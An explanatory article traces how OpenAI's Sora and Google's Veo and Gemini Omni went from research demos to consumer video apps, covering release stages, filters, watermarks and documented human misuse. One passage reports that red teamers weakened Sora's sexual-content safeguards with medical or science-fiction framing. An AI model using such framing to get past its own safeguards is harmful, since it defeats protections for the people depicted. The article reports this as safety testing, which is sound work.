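# Why AI labs turn video generators into mass consumer products, and whether their safeguards last

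## What are a video model's release stages and safeguards?

A video generator is an AI model that makes a short clip, now usually with sound, from a written prompt, a picture or another video. Well-known examples are OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo and Gemini Omni. Between 2024 and 2026, AI companies took these models from closed demonstrations to apps with millions of users. They let in more people and turned on more features at each stage, and relied on filters and labels to limit misuse.

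### From noise to a clip

The standard method is diffusion. Engineers compress videos into a compact numerical form, add random noise, and train a neural network to remove it, using each video's caption as a guide. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes some at each of several dozen steps, following the user's prompt, until a coherent scene remains. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), Sora works on many frames at once, which helps a person look the same after going out of view. Veo 3 removes noise from picture and sound together, according to Google's technical report *Veo*.

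All this takes far more computation than writing text, because the network goes through the whole clip again at every step. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out the arithmetic for WAN2.1, a model that anyone can download. The network handles the compressed clip as tokens, small units that each cover a patch of the picture over a few frames. For T frames of height H and width W in pixels, the number of tokens is

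ℓ = (1 + T/4) × (H/16) × (W/16).

A clip of 81 frames at 720 × 1280 pixels, a little over five seconds long, comes to about 76,000 tokens. At each of 50 steps, the network compares every token with every other, so doubling the clip's length roughly quadruples that part of the work. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, the larger version of WAN2.1 took 31 minutes and used about 415 watt-hours to make such a clip. The lightest model in the comparison took less than a second, but it made only 16 small frames.

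Prices give a rough idea of the gap with text. On the developer price list that Google had online in October 2026, Gemini Omni Flash cost $17.50 per million tokens of video and $9 per million tokens of text, and one second of 720p video counted as 5,792 tokens. A ten-second clip therefore cost about $1.01. A written answer of 500 tokens from the same model cost less than half a cent, some 225 times less. (These are list prices, and Google's own costs may be higher or lower.)

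### The stages of a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Consumer video products fall in the middle of that range. The company runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter each request, limit how much each person generates, and close accounts. It loses most of that control once people can download the model.

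Within the middle range, companies tend to pass through some or all of these stages:

| Stage | Who can use the model | What it adds | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement only | Company staff | Sample clips, perhaps a paper | Little misuse, but outsiders see only hand-picked clips |
| Chosen testers | Invited artists, researchers and safety testers | Real requests and criticism | Leaks; testers may behave unlike the public |
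| Waitlist or invitations | Ordinary users, in batches | A first look at everyday use | Strangers with unknown motives |
| Paid product | Any eligible customer | Editing tools, longer clips, downloads | Clips circulate outside the service |
| Free app with a feed | Almost anyone with a phone | Sharing, comments, videos of friends | Cheap repeated attempts, and a ready audience for harmful clips |
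| Programming interface (API) | Software developers and their customers | Automated generation inside other products | High volume, from end users whom the model's owner may not know |

In October 2022 Google announced a video model but did not release it. *Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that turned a line of text into 5.3-second high-definition clips. On the project's web page, Google Research's *Imagen Video*, the team wrote that it would release neither the model nor its code until it had mitigated its concerns. In internal trials, the team had filtered both prompts and finished videos, and judged that this could remove much of the explicit and violent material. Social biases and stereotypes were harder to detect, and the model had learned from what the team called "problematic data". Companies later made prompt and output filters the core of the safeguards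 in their consumer products, so the basic design already existed when Google held its model back.

A research preview is a period in which a company only shows a model or opens it to a chosen few. The word "preview" doesn't reliably show how many people have access, though. Google Cloud's August 2026 listing *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* gives the model's formal launch stage as "Preview", but business customers worldwide could already use it on a pay-as-you-go basis.

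A staged release gives the developer time between steps to watch for abuse and study harms, though there is no standard interval. Solaiman's example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Staging can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, meaning that it releases early with limits, watches what people do and adjusts the safeguards. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) records that the company offered Sora 2 by invitation first and through a programming interface later.

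Companies release features in stages, just as they open access to users in stages. Gemini Omni Flash can change what a person in a video says, but Google DeepMind withheld that ability at launch while it worked out how to offer it safely, according to *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026). A headline about a launch therefore may not show which of the model's abilities people can use.

The jump to a free app probably matters most for misuse. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues that release decisions get too much attention compared with how easy a system is to use. An interface that needs no technical skill brings in both people who benefit and people who want to do harm, and more of each as it scales. High prices for good output can deter abusers, and a free app removes that obstacle. The paper also points out that the effect of AI-made disinformation is limited by its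 distribution. An app with a feed provides that distribution. A programming interface has different risks and controls. The owner can monitor and cap traffic, but thieves can steal access keys, and outside developers can build single-purpose apps on top, as some have done with image models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

### One request through the safety stack

The filters around a model make up its safety stack. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague and asks for a clip of him staggering drunk out of the office party. Generating video from an uploaded picture is called image-to-video, and the filters can block this request at several points.

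The prompt check comes before any generation. It mainly uses classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a text, image or sound is to fall into a forbidden category, along with blocklists of words. OpenAI's filters for the first Sora examined the text and the upload together, because each can be harmless alone but harmful in combination. (Google's report gives the example of the caption "image of a pig" on a video of someone from a marginalised group.) OpenAI also had a language model rewrite prompts, partly to remove the names of public figures. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the Sora app also required users to declare that any real people shown in their photos had consented. In the example, the user makes that declaration, and the colleague may not know about it.

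If the request passes, the model generates the clip, and slower, more precise checks can run while it does without delaying the user.

The output check comes next. It catches requests that got past the prompt filters, as well as innocent requests that went wrong. For example, a user who types "a video of a civil conflict" may get far more gore than they asked for. The classifiers may not check every frame. For the first Sora, OpenAI scanned two frames per second for child safety and one per second for deceptive election content. In a video with 24 frames per second, the child safety scan checked one frame in twelve, so it could miss something that appeared only briefly. For Sora 2, OpenAI added a scan of the soundtrack's transcript and a separate AI model, called a monitor, trained to reason about its content rules. If any of these checks finds a violation, the user gets no video. OpenAI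 still uses this design; in September 2026 it described blocking both inputs and outputs for its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5.

A clip that passes goes out with provenance signals, which are marks showing that AI made it. The most obvious is a visible watermark, which moved around the picture on Sora's videos. Another is metadata that follows C2PA, an industry standard for storing a signed record of a file's origin with the file. The non-technical name for this record is a Content Credential. The signature lets anyone check whether the record has been tampered with, but C2PA (2025) states explicitly that Content Credentials don't establish whether the record is true. A screen recording of the clip also won't contain the metadata.

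Hidden watermarks address this by putting the signal in the picture or sound itself, as Google's SynthID does. A watermark can hold very little data, so the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* proposes pairing the metadata with a watermark that carries a short identifier and a pointer to the full signed record. If the metadata disappears, software that can read the watermark can still find the record.

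After a video is delivered, the safeguards depend more on people. In the Sora app, automated systems scanned everything in the feed, with stricter limits than for private clips, and human reviewers focused on the most serious harms. Users could report a video, a profile, a comment or a message, and OpenAI could remove the material and penalise the account. Reports matter because some harms can't be seen in the video itself. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate as fiction but becomes disinformation when someone posts it as news. Similarly, the video of the drunken colleague doesn't show whether he knew about the joke.

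### Measuring a filter

Developers find weaknesses in their safeguards by red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system produce content it should not. For example, testers of the first Sora found that a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI then added more safeguards. Developers can also turn red-teaming prompts into a fixed test and count how many get past the safeguards.

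Three numbers describe the result. The block rate, also called recall, is the share of forbidden cases that the stack stops. The Sora 2 card reports it as not_unsafe. Precision is the share of blocked cases that were forbidden. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the stack blocks. The Sora 2 card instead reports the share of harmless requests that get through, as not_overrefuse.

In a hypothetical example, a filter receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 are forbidden and 950 are harmless. It scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer chooses.

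| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests blocked (of 50) | 45 | 49 |
| Harmless requests blocked (of 950) | 19 | 95 |
| Block rate | 90% | 98% |
| Precision | 45/64 = 70% | 49/144 = 34% |
| Over-refusal | 2% | 10% |

The strict setting stops four more forbidden requests and turns away 76 more harmless ones. This happens because some harmless requests score as high as forbidden ones. A classifier gives a beach holiday some score for nudity and a stage fight some score for violence, so a cut-off low enough to catch the last disguised violations also blocks these harmless scenes. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but moving the cut-off reduces one and increases the other. In OpenAI's test of its filter for detecting real children, the filter caught about 98% of them but wrongly flagged nearly a third of the cartoon and other fictitious children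 as real. Developers can set different cut-offs in different parts of a product, and OpenAI was stricter with uploaded images than with text prompts.

Precision also depends on how common forbidden requests are. Suppose the strict filter screens a million requests, of which only one in 1,000 is forbidden. It stops 980 of the 1,000 forbidden requests but also 99,900 harmless ones, so the same filter's precision falls to about 1%. Precision measured on a test set full of forbidden prompts is therefore a poor guide to how often an app will block ordinary users' harmless requests.

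A block rate alone is not enough either. Google points out in its report on Veo that a model that refused every request would break no content rule but would be useless. Solaiman and colleagues note that mistaken blocks can also drive users away, which gives the product's owner a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

Figures like these reach the public mostly through system cards, in which developers describe a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The format grew out of datasheets for training data and model cards for models, and OpenAI used it in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E 2. Google publishes a shorter version called a model card, which it describes as "essential, summarized information". In each case the developer writes the document, picks the test prompts, sets the cut-offs, runs or commissions the tests, and decides which results to publish. At Google, a separate internal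 team runs some of the evaluations on test data withheld from the model's builders, and an internal council reviews the results before a release. But Solaiman and colleagues found that developers rarely if ever share how they decide whether to release a model.

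## How did Sora go from research demo to social app?

Between February 2024 and September 2026, Sora went through nearly every release stage in the table above before OpenAI shut it down. The company kept changing who could use Sora and what they could upload. The upload rules matter most to people who never signed up, like the colleague in the office-party example.

### The demonstration and the artists

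In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, a model that could make videos up to a minute long, and published a page of sample clips. One showed a woman in a black leather jacket walking down a neon-lit street in Tokyo. OpenAI said that Sora had generated every clip on the page and that none had been modified. The public could not yet use the model, which OpenAI presented as research on teaching AI to simulate the physical world. Early that year, red teamers tested a version that had none of the later product's safeguards.

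OpenAI then gave a group of visual artists, designers and filmmakers access to Sora. By December 2024, more than 300 people in over 60 countries had made more than 500,000 requests, according to OpenAI's system card for the first Sora. That averages about six requests per person per day over nine months.

The artists explained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI decided to let paying users download clips without one, though the C2PA metadata stayed in the file. Their feedback also led OpenAI to conclude that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allows. The artists valued being able to start a video from a photo or film of a real person, but OpenAI considered this risky enough to hold back from most customers at launch.

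On 26 November 2024 some of Sora's testers, calling themselves Sora PR Puppets, set up a page for generating Sora videos on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also published an open letter accusing OpenAI of using hundreds of artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and objected that the company had to approve each clip before an artist could share it. Anyone who found the page could use Sora for about three hours, until OpenAI suspended access for all the artists. OpenAI responded that taking part was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback.

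The protesters had leaked access to Sora, but not the model. Their page passed requests to OpenAI's servers, so the company could stop it by cutting the connection. Stability AI could not do that after the Stable Diffusion leak.

The system card OpenAI published two weeks later supports part of the complaint. The company wrote that data from the artists' requests had helped it improve the model's behaviour and adherence to safety rules, and that it had used prompts from the programme to test its filters. The artists may well have taken part voluntarily, but they were doing useful testing work for OpenAI.

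### December 2024: a paid product for adults

On 9 December 2024 OpenAI opened Sora to paying customers. *Sora is here* (2024) announced Sora Turbo, a faster version with its own website, at no extra charge for ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers. Users had to be at least 18, and ChatGPT's business and education plans were not included. The service was available wherever ChatGPT was, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

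Plus subscribers could make up to 50 low-resolution clips a month, and Pro subscribers ten times as many. Clips ran for up to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had advertised in February. The site already had two feeds of other people's videos, called Featured and Recent, but it was mainly an editing tool. For example, users could set out a storyboard, extend a clip or blend two clips.

Subscribers could upload pictures and videos to work from, but only a small, closely monitored pilot group could upload media showing real people, and even they could not upload images of minors. Other users got a notice that a video made from such an upload would fail, at no charge. Users quoted it in *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One customer called the rule a bait and switch because so many of OpenAI's promotional clips had people in them.

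The rule covered only uploads. Users could still describe people in a text prompt, subject to OpenAI's prompt rewriting and a policy against using anyone's likeness without permission. OpenAI intended to let more users upload media showing people as it improved its protections against deepfakes, but set no date.

So the December launch let in far more people than the artists' programme had, but gave most of them less freedom with real faces.

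### September 2025: an invitation-only social app

OpenAI launched a second model, Sora 2, on 30 September 2025, together with an iPhone app called Sora. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), users could make videos, remix other people's and scroll through a feed, all for free at first. The clips now had speech and sound effects. OpenAI had opened the app to all its employees only the week before, though the Sora team had been trying out its main feature for several months.

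That feature was cameo, which OpenAI later renamed Characters. A user recorded a short video with sound to confirm their identity and capture their face and voice. They then chose who else could put them in a clip.

The Sora app launched by invitation only, in the United States and Canada. OpenAI gave two reasons for the invitations. It wrote in its launch post that they would make sure people joined with their friends, since the app was built around making videos of each other. In its system card summary, it listed them among its safety measures, as a way to limit early access while it learned how people used the model. Invitations can serve both purposes, so a decision to drop them may have more to do with growth than with safety.

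Unlike the first Sora, the app was open to teenagers. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) set out the limits for them. The app did not recommend their profiles to adults, and adults could not start a conversation with them. It also limited how long teenagers could keep scrolling, unless a parent changed the setting. Parents could turn off direct messages or the personalised feed through ChatGPT's parental controls.

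By default, the feed favoured people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user to make one. Users could also tell the feed in plain words what they wanted to see. OpenAI wrote that it was not optimising for time spent scrolling, and that its only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity.

The upload rules became stricter than they had been for the first Sora. OpenAI barred all video uploads, along with any picture showing a photorealistic person. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described the result for ordinary users, who could make ten-second clips from a prompt or from a photo without people in it. The approved way to put a real person in a video was therefore a cameo that the person had recorded. OpenAI also took measures to block public figures who had not made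 one. Every clip that left the app had a visible watermark, including those of paying customers, who had been able to download clean copies from the first Sora. (That older version stayed online alongside the new one.)

### October 2025 to March 2026: wider access

Within a week, OpenAI also opened Sora 2 to software developers. Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API* (2025) reported that the company released a programming interface for the model at its DevDay conference on 6 October 2025. Developers could build Sora 2 into their own products, and their customers could use it without an invitation to the app. The creative-software company FLORA, for example, was offering Sora 2 to its users by the following day.

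Developers faced tighter content rules than app users. FLORA's *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025) passed these rules on to its customers. The developer interface rejected real people, input pictures with human faces, and copyrighted characters and music, and allowed only material suitable for under-18s. It had no equivalent of recording one's own cameo. OpenAI promised a setting for more adult material, but its developer guide still described that setting as a future feature after the interface had closed. OpenAI later let business customers ask its sales staff about exceptions for human likenesses.

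At the end of October OpenAI relaxed the ban on video uploads in the app. Users could upload a short clip of a pet, toy or other object and turn it into a reusable character, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora*. They could keep the character private, share it with mutual followers or open it to everyone. The feature did not cover people. Around the same time, the celebrity-video company Cameo sued OpenAI over the word "cameo".

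OpenAI also made the app easier to access. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped the invitation codes in four countries for a limited time and had brought the app to Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. The app had been invitation-only in those four countries for about a month. An Android version, which Digital Watch's *OpenAI rolls out pet-centric AI video features and social tools in Sora* described as coming soon, arrived in November.

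OpenAI was still adding features to Sora in March 2026. TechInformed, citing the company's changelog, reported that on 12 March OpenAI gave developers longer clips, higher resolution and a way to extend a finished video. Repeated extensions could now bring a single video to two minutes. On 13 March OpenAI withdrew the first version of Sora in the United States and told users to download any images and videos they wanted to keep before it removed them. On 19 March it added an editor to the app and the website.

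### Photos of other people

The largest change to the upload rules also came in early 2026, when OpenAI wrote in a safety note dated 23 March that users could now make videos from photos of family and friends. Users had to confirm that they had consent and the right to upload the photo. OpenAI promised stricter filters for these videos than for cameos, and a visible watermark on any that were shared.

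OpenAI gave no start date in the note, and the change probably came a little earlier. BestHub's *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, an undated blog post, reported that eligible users could upload photos of people starting "this week". The post linked the decision to competition from Seedance 2.0, a video model the Chinese company ByteDance released in February. If that is right, the change took effect between mid-February and 23 March 2026. However, the post is a weak source. It describes a "stylized processing" step, thought to alter faces slightly, that OpenAI's note does not include. Either OpenAI had dropped that step by the time of the note or the post is wrong about it.

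Consent worked differently for uploaded photos than for cameos. To make a cameo, a person had to record their own face, and they could later see every video that used it, including other people's drafts, and withdraw permission. When someone uploaded a photo, they vouched for the consent of everyone in it. The note describes no way for the pictured person to confirm or refuse beforehand, and someone without a Sora account might never find out.

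OpenAI also changed its rules on images of children. With the first Sora, it rejected any request to animate a picture of someone under 18, even from the pilot group. In its March 2026 note, it wrote only that images with children or young-looking people would get still stricter moderation, which implies that it could now accept some of them.

It is hard to tell how many uploads got through in practice. When BestHub tested the feature, the filters let only a small fraction pass. The written rule was looser, but the feature may still have been nearly unusable for many users. People could use it for between five and eleven weeks before the app closed, depending on when the feature began.

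### The closure

On 24 March 2026, the day after the safety note, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. This included the app, the website and the API, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, and OpenAI said the main reason was that it needed the computing power elsewhere. In its farewell post, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company promised to give dates later.

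OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and planned to close the programming interface on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The app had been open for just under seven months. Users could export their videos and spend leftover credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI would eventually delete whatever was left on its servers.

OpenAI shut down the Sora 2 models and the developer interface on 24 September 2026, as planned, according to a notice at the top of its developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*. It offered no one-to-one replacement. Developers kept access for five months longer than the public.

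OpenAI does not appear to have offered a video generator since. In mid-November 2026, its launch page for Sora 2 pointed visitors to image creation in ChatGPT.

OpenAI may revive Sora through another company. The Information reported the plan in October 2026 in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. OpenAI was in talks with a startup founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora head Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, according to Yang Liang's *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (2026), a summary in Chinese. The startup would turn Sora into software for film production. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the startup would get the model itself. A month earlier, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* had reported that the founders planned to train their own video models. If the deal goes through,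 Sora will return as a tool for professionals much like those who tested it in 2024.

### Which limits changed

When OpenAI opened Sora to a much larger group, it usually started with stricter upload rules than the previous group had, then relaxed them. Most of the first paying customers could not upload material showing people, a feature the artists had valued. The first users of the Sora 2 app could not upload any video. OpenAI allowed videos of pets and objects after a month, and photos of people within six months.

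By the time it announced the closure, OpenAI had dropped the adults-only rule, the need for a subscription and the general ban on photos of people. It had also loosened its rules on pictures of children, and it no longer put a visible watermark on all Sora 2 videos, only on "many" of them. Over the same months, it tightened some other limits. People with a cameo could turn on a stricter setting that restricted embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance, and anyone they blocked could no longer use their cameo. The default ban on real people in the API lasted to the end.

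This sequence matches OpenAI's description of iterative deployment. But its March 2026 note included no figures on misuse, complaints or blocked uploads, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's experience with cameos supported the move to photos of other people, or whether it was responding to competition.

| Date | Who could use Sora | What they could upload | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
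| February 2024 | OpenAI staff and red teamers | Nothing from the public | The public could only watch sample clips |
| 2024, until December | 300+ artists, designers and filmmakers | Their own material, apparently including real people | OpenAI approved clips before artists shared them, according to the protesters |
| 26 November 2024 | Anyone who found the leaked page, for about three hours | Unclear | OpenAI cut off access |
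| 9 December 2024 | Adults with ChatGPT Plus or Pro, outside the UK, Switzerland and the EEA | Pictures and videos without people; a pilot group could include adults | No uploads of minors |
| 30 September 2025 | Invited iPhone users in the US and Canada, including teenagers | Photos without people; their own face and voice through cameo | No other video uploads; visible watermark on every clip |
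| 6 October 2025 | Developers and their customers | Pictures without human faces | No real people |
| October–November 2025 | More countries, Android users, and for a time anyone in four countries | Also short clips of pets and objects | Still no photos of people |
| By 23 March 2026 | Eligible app users | Also photos of other people, if the user declared that they had consented | Stricter filters, above all for children |
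| 26 April 2026 | Developers and their customers only | As the interface allowed | App and website closed |
| 24 September 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Programming interface closed |

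## How did Google bring Veo and Gemini Omni to consumers?

Google mostly put its video models into products people already used, such as YouTube, the Gemini chatbot and its office software, while OpenAI built a separate social app around Sora. Google's approach makes its releases harder to follow, because the same model could be free in one product, part of a subscription in another and missing from a third on the same day.

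| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Veo | Selected creators, through a waitlist |
| December 2024 | Veo 2 | More people from the waitlist |
| February 2025 | Veo 2 in YouTube Shorts | Free in the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| April 2025 | Veo 2 in the Gemini app | Paying subscribers worldwide |
| 20 May 2025 | Veo 3, with sound | Ultra subscribers in the US, at about $250 a month |
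| July 2025 | Veo 3 in the Gemini app | Also Pro subscribers, in more than 150 countries |
| September 2025 | A faster Veo 3 in YouTube Shorts | Free in five countries |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash | Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide; free in YouTube Shorts and YouTube Create |
| 16 July 2026 | Omni Flash and avatars in Google Vids | Avatars for adults only, in English, and not in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK |
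| 27 August 2026 | Omni 1.1 Flash | Developers; Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers in Flow |
| 5 November 2026 | Omni 1.2 Flash | Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app; free in Vids and, at least in part, in Flow; developers and businesses |

(Plus, Pro and Ultra are Google's AI subscriptions, from cheapest to most expensive. Flow is a website for making scenes and joining them together, and Vids is the video editor in Google's office software.)

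### Three versions of Veo

Google announced Veo three months after OpenAI first showed Sora, and limited access in much the same way. A few creators could try it in an experimental tool, while everyone else could only watch sample clips. On the day of the announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) described extending its SynthID watermark to video, so the watermark was ready well before the public had access to Veo.

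Veo 2 reached YouTube about two months after its announcement. Google first released Veo 3 to a much smaller group, Americans who paid for its most expensive plan. Veo 3 was Google's first video model to generate speech and sound effects along with the picture, in clips of up to eight seconds. Over the next four months, Google opened it to cheaper plans, more countries and finally YouTube users who paid nothing.

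Abuse was a problem in the first weeks of Veo 3 despite its high price, which counts against the suggestion by Solaiman and colleagues that high prices deter abusers.

### What people made with Veo 3

On 1 July 2025, six weeks after the launch, the US media watchdog Media Matters published *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*, which described dozens of scenes from hateful TikTok clips. Many showed Black people as monkeys or criminals. Other clips mocked Jewish, Asian and South Asian people, or showed drivers running over protesters. In one, a man cheerfully narrated his day in a Nazi concentration camp.

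Media Matters identified the clips by their length and other clues. None ran longer than eight seconds, unless someone had joined several short clips together. Each also had a "Veo" label in the corner, a caption, hashtag or username that mentioned Veo 3 or AI, or obvious errors such as gibberish text. The label is good evidence, but a short clip with gibberish text could have come from another company's model, and Media Matters wrote only that the videos were "seemingly" made with Veo 3.

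Media Matters gave view counts for 19 videos, which add up to about 32 million views. A single clip, in which a white police officer spots "a Black one" and opens fire, had 14.2 million. About half of the 19 had fewer than 400,000 views each. Media Matters did not report how it had searched or how many videos it had found in total, so its figures can't show how common such clips were among everything people made with Veo. They do show that a small number of clips can reach a very large audience, even if few people have access to the model.

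TikTok said it had removed the accounts in the report and had banned many of them before publication, according to The Verge's *Racist videos made with AI are going viral on TikTok*. The Verge found some of the same videos on YouTube, with fewer views. Google did not immediately respond to The Verge's request for comment.

A case on YouTube is more awkward for Google because it owned both the generator and the platform. In principle, it could trace a violent clip to the account that made it and fix the filter that let it through. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* described a channel called Woman Shot A.I, which opened on 20 June 2025. It posted 27 graphic videos, all with the Veo watermark, and drew more than 175,000 views. YouTube removed the channel only after 404 Media asked about it.

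Other users passed off Veo clips as news. Annie Lab's *False* (2025), by a fact-checking group in Hong Kong, examined a viral clip of a television reporter, apparently in Mexico City, watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. People took it for a real broadcast even though it had both the Veo logo and SynthID. 404 Media found a fake report about police clearing a homeless camp in Washington that had 146,000 views and the Veo watermark in the corner. It had to scroll past many approving comments to find any that called the video fake. AAP's *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* reported that Australian fact-checkers had found the same watermark on a video of an invented anti-war protest.

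So the visible label helped journalists and fact-checkers much more than ordinary viewers. It does even less against the racist clips, because most of their viewers knew that AI had made them. Media Matters notes that racist cartoons never needed to look real to spread racist beliefs.

### Gemini Omni: a wide launch with fewer features

Google launched Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI closed the Sora app. Omni replaced Veo inside the Gemini app, according to Digital Camera World. It accepts text, pictures, video and some audio in one request, and users can edit a clip by asking for changes in conversation, such as dimming the lights or moving the camera behind a violinist's shoulder.

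Veo 3 was first available on one expensive plan in one country. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google opened Omni to all three paid plans worldwide on the first day, and to free users of YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app that same week. The restrictions at launch were mostly on features. Google capped clips at ten seconds, which it described as a choice to make the tool easier to offer to many people and not as a limit of the model, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026). Users could supply audio only as a voice reference. Developers had to wait some weeks for the programming interface, which at launch did not let them supply audio or extend a scene, The Decoder reported.

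Google loosened most of these limits within six months. In August, it announced scene extension in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. The model uses up to ten seconds of an existing clip to continue it in ten-second steps, to a total of 40 seconds. Users could also supply up to three seconds of video as a reference for a character or a movement. In November, version 1.2 raised the length of a single clip to 15 seconds, and Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) also announced a lower price. According to Yang Liang's *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布* (2026), a summary in Chinese, Google also improved speech and lip-syncing and let users control several speakers in one scene.

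Google also expanded free access. Nokiapoweruser, a minor technology site, reported that Google had added a free daily allowance of Omni in Flow. That fits the terms of version 1.2 described in Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). Only Ultra subscribers could make 15-second clips in the Gemini app, but anyone could make them in Vids at no extra cost. Safety probably doesn't explain the difference, since Google is unlikely to have given longer clips to free users of Vids on the same day if it had thought them dangerous. More likely, it was managing demand or trying to sell subscriptions.

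### Speech editing and the confusion over avatars

Reports disagreed about what Google had held back in May. The headline of The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) ended "with avatar mode held back". An avatar is a digital copy of the user's own face and voice, so this would have meant Google had postponed the feature most like Sora's cameo.

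The Next Web's headline was wrong. In the article itself, The Next Web described avatars as part of the release and speech editing as the feature Google was withholding. Google's launch post supports the article, because in it Google invited users to make videos with their own voice through avatars "to start". The next day, Chrome Unboxed, a site about Google products, published a hands-on account, *Going hands-on with Google’s new Gemini Omni AI avatar feature* (Payne, 2026). Android Authority later reported that Google was rolling the feature out "more widely" to paying users, so some subscribers may not have had it at first.

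Google DeepMind did restrict the ability to change what a person in an existing video says, at least "for now". The caution makes sense, because the face, the room and the movements can all reveal that a fully generated video is fake. If someone changes one sentence in a real recording of a colleague's speech at the office party, almost everything in the clip is still genuine, and people who were there would recognise the room and his clothes.

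An early test seems to show the restriction in effect. For *Hands-On Testing Google Gemini Omni*, Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, generated a clip of a man talking to his reflection and then asked Omni to change his lines. The first clip was decent, but the change failed badly. The testers attributed the failure to a weakness in the model, but Google's block may have caused it instead. If so, the block covered invented people as well as real ones.

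Google does not appear to have lifted the restriction since. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's product page for Omni listed many kinds of editing, including swapping a character while keeping the original movement and dialogue, but it did not list changing what someone says. The business version of Omni 1.1 did not accept audio, according to Google Cloud.

Other features have come close to speech editing, though. Several of Google's own examples of scene extension leave a character's original words unchanged but add new lines after them. In one, a man in a blue sweater asks whether someone's father went out on the boat too, and the next extension adds a few lines about the harbour as the camera pulls back. This might work nearly as well as speech editing for someone who wants to make a real person appear to say something false. Google's sample code continues a clip that Omni generated earlier,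 and the announcement does not make clear whether users could also extend uploaded footage of a real person. If they could, the restriction on speech editing would protect much less than it seems to.

### Recording an avatar

To make an avatar, a user opens Gemini on a computer, scans a code with a phone and records their face and voice. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* requires the account owner to make the recording personally, be at least 18 and have a paid plan. There must be no other voices in the recording and no other people or pictures of faces in the background. Avatars work only in English and are not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, although Omni is available to subscribers worldwide.

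Nicole Brichtova, a product director at Google DeepMind, told reporters at the launch that users read out a series of numbers in the recording. This presumably makes it harder to sign up with an old video of somebody else, because that video is unlikely to include the right numbers.

Once the avatar exists, the user types @ and their username to put themselves in a scene, such as singing with an orchestra. Google later brought avatars to still images, according to its *Gemini Drops*, and to Vids, where companies' administrators can turn the feature off (Google, 2026). Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker* that in Vids, too, people can use only their own image with their own account.

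This permission is much narrower than the one in the Sora app, where people could let friends, or everyone, put them in videos. A Google avatar has no such setting, so users can't let strangers use their face and then regret the results, and Google doesn't have to work out which uses of someone's face that person would accept. The restriction also rules out Sora's main attraction, which was that friends could make videos of each other. Users who change their minds can delete the recording, and Google then removes the face and voice data from its systems, but this doesn't delete videos they have already made.

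The avatar rules don't cover footage that users upload, which Omni can also edit. Google's launch examples included clips of people, such as one whose arm turns into mirror-like material at a touch. By contrast, OpenAI barred both video uploads and photorealistic pictures of people when it launched Sora 2.

According to a summary by AI Directory, Allison Johnson of The Verge gave Omni a neutral selfie video in Flow and asked for clips of herself eating spaghetti, sitting on a plane and posing in front of the Eiffel Tower. Her husband believed the spaghetti clip was real. The only signs of forgery were small, such as repeated people in the background.

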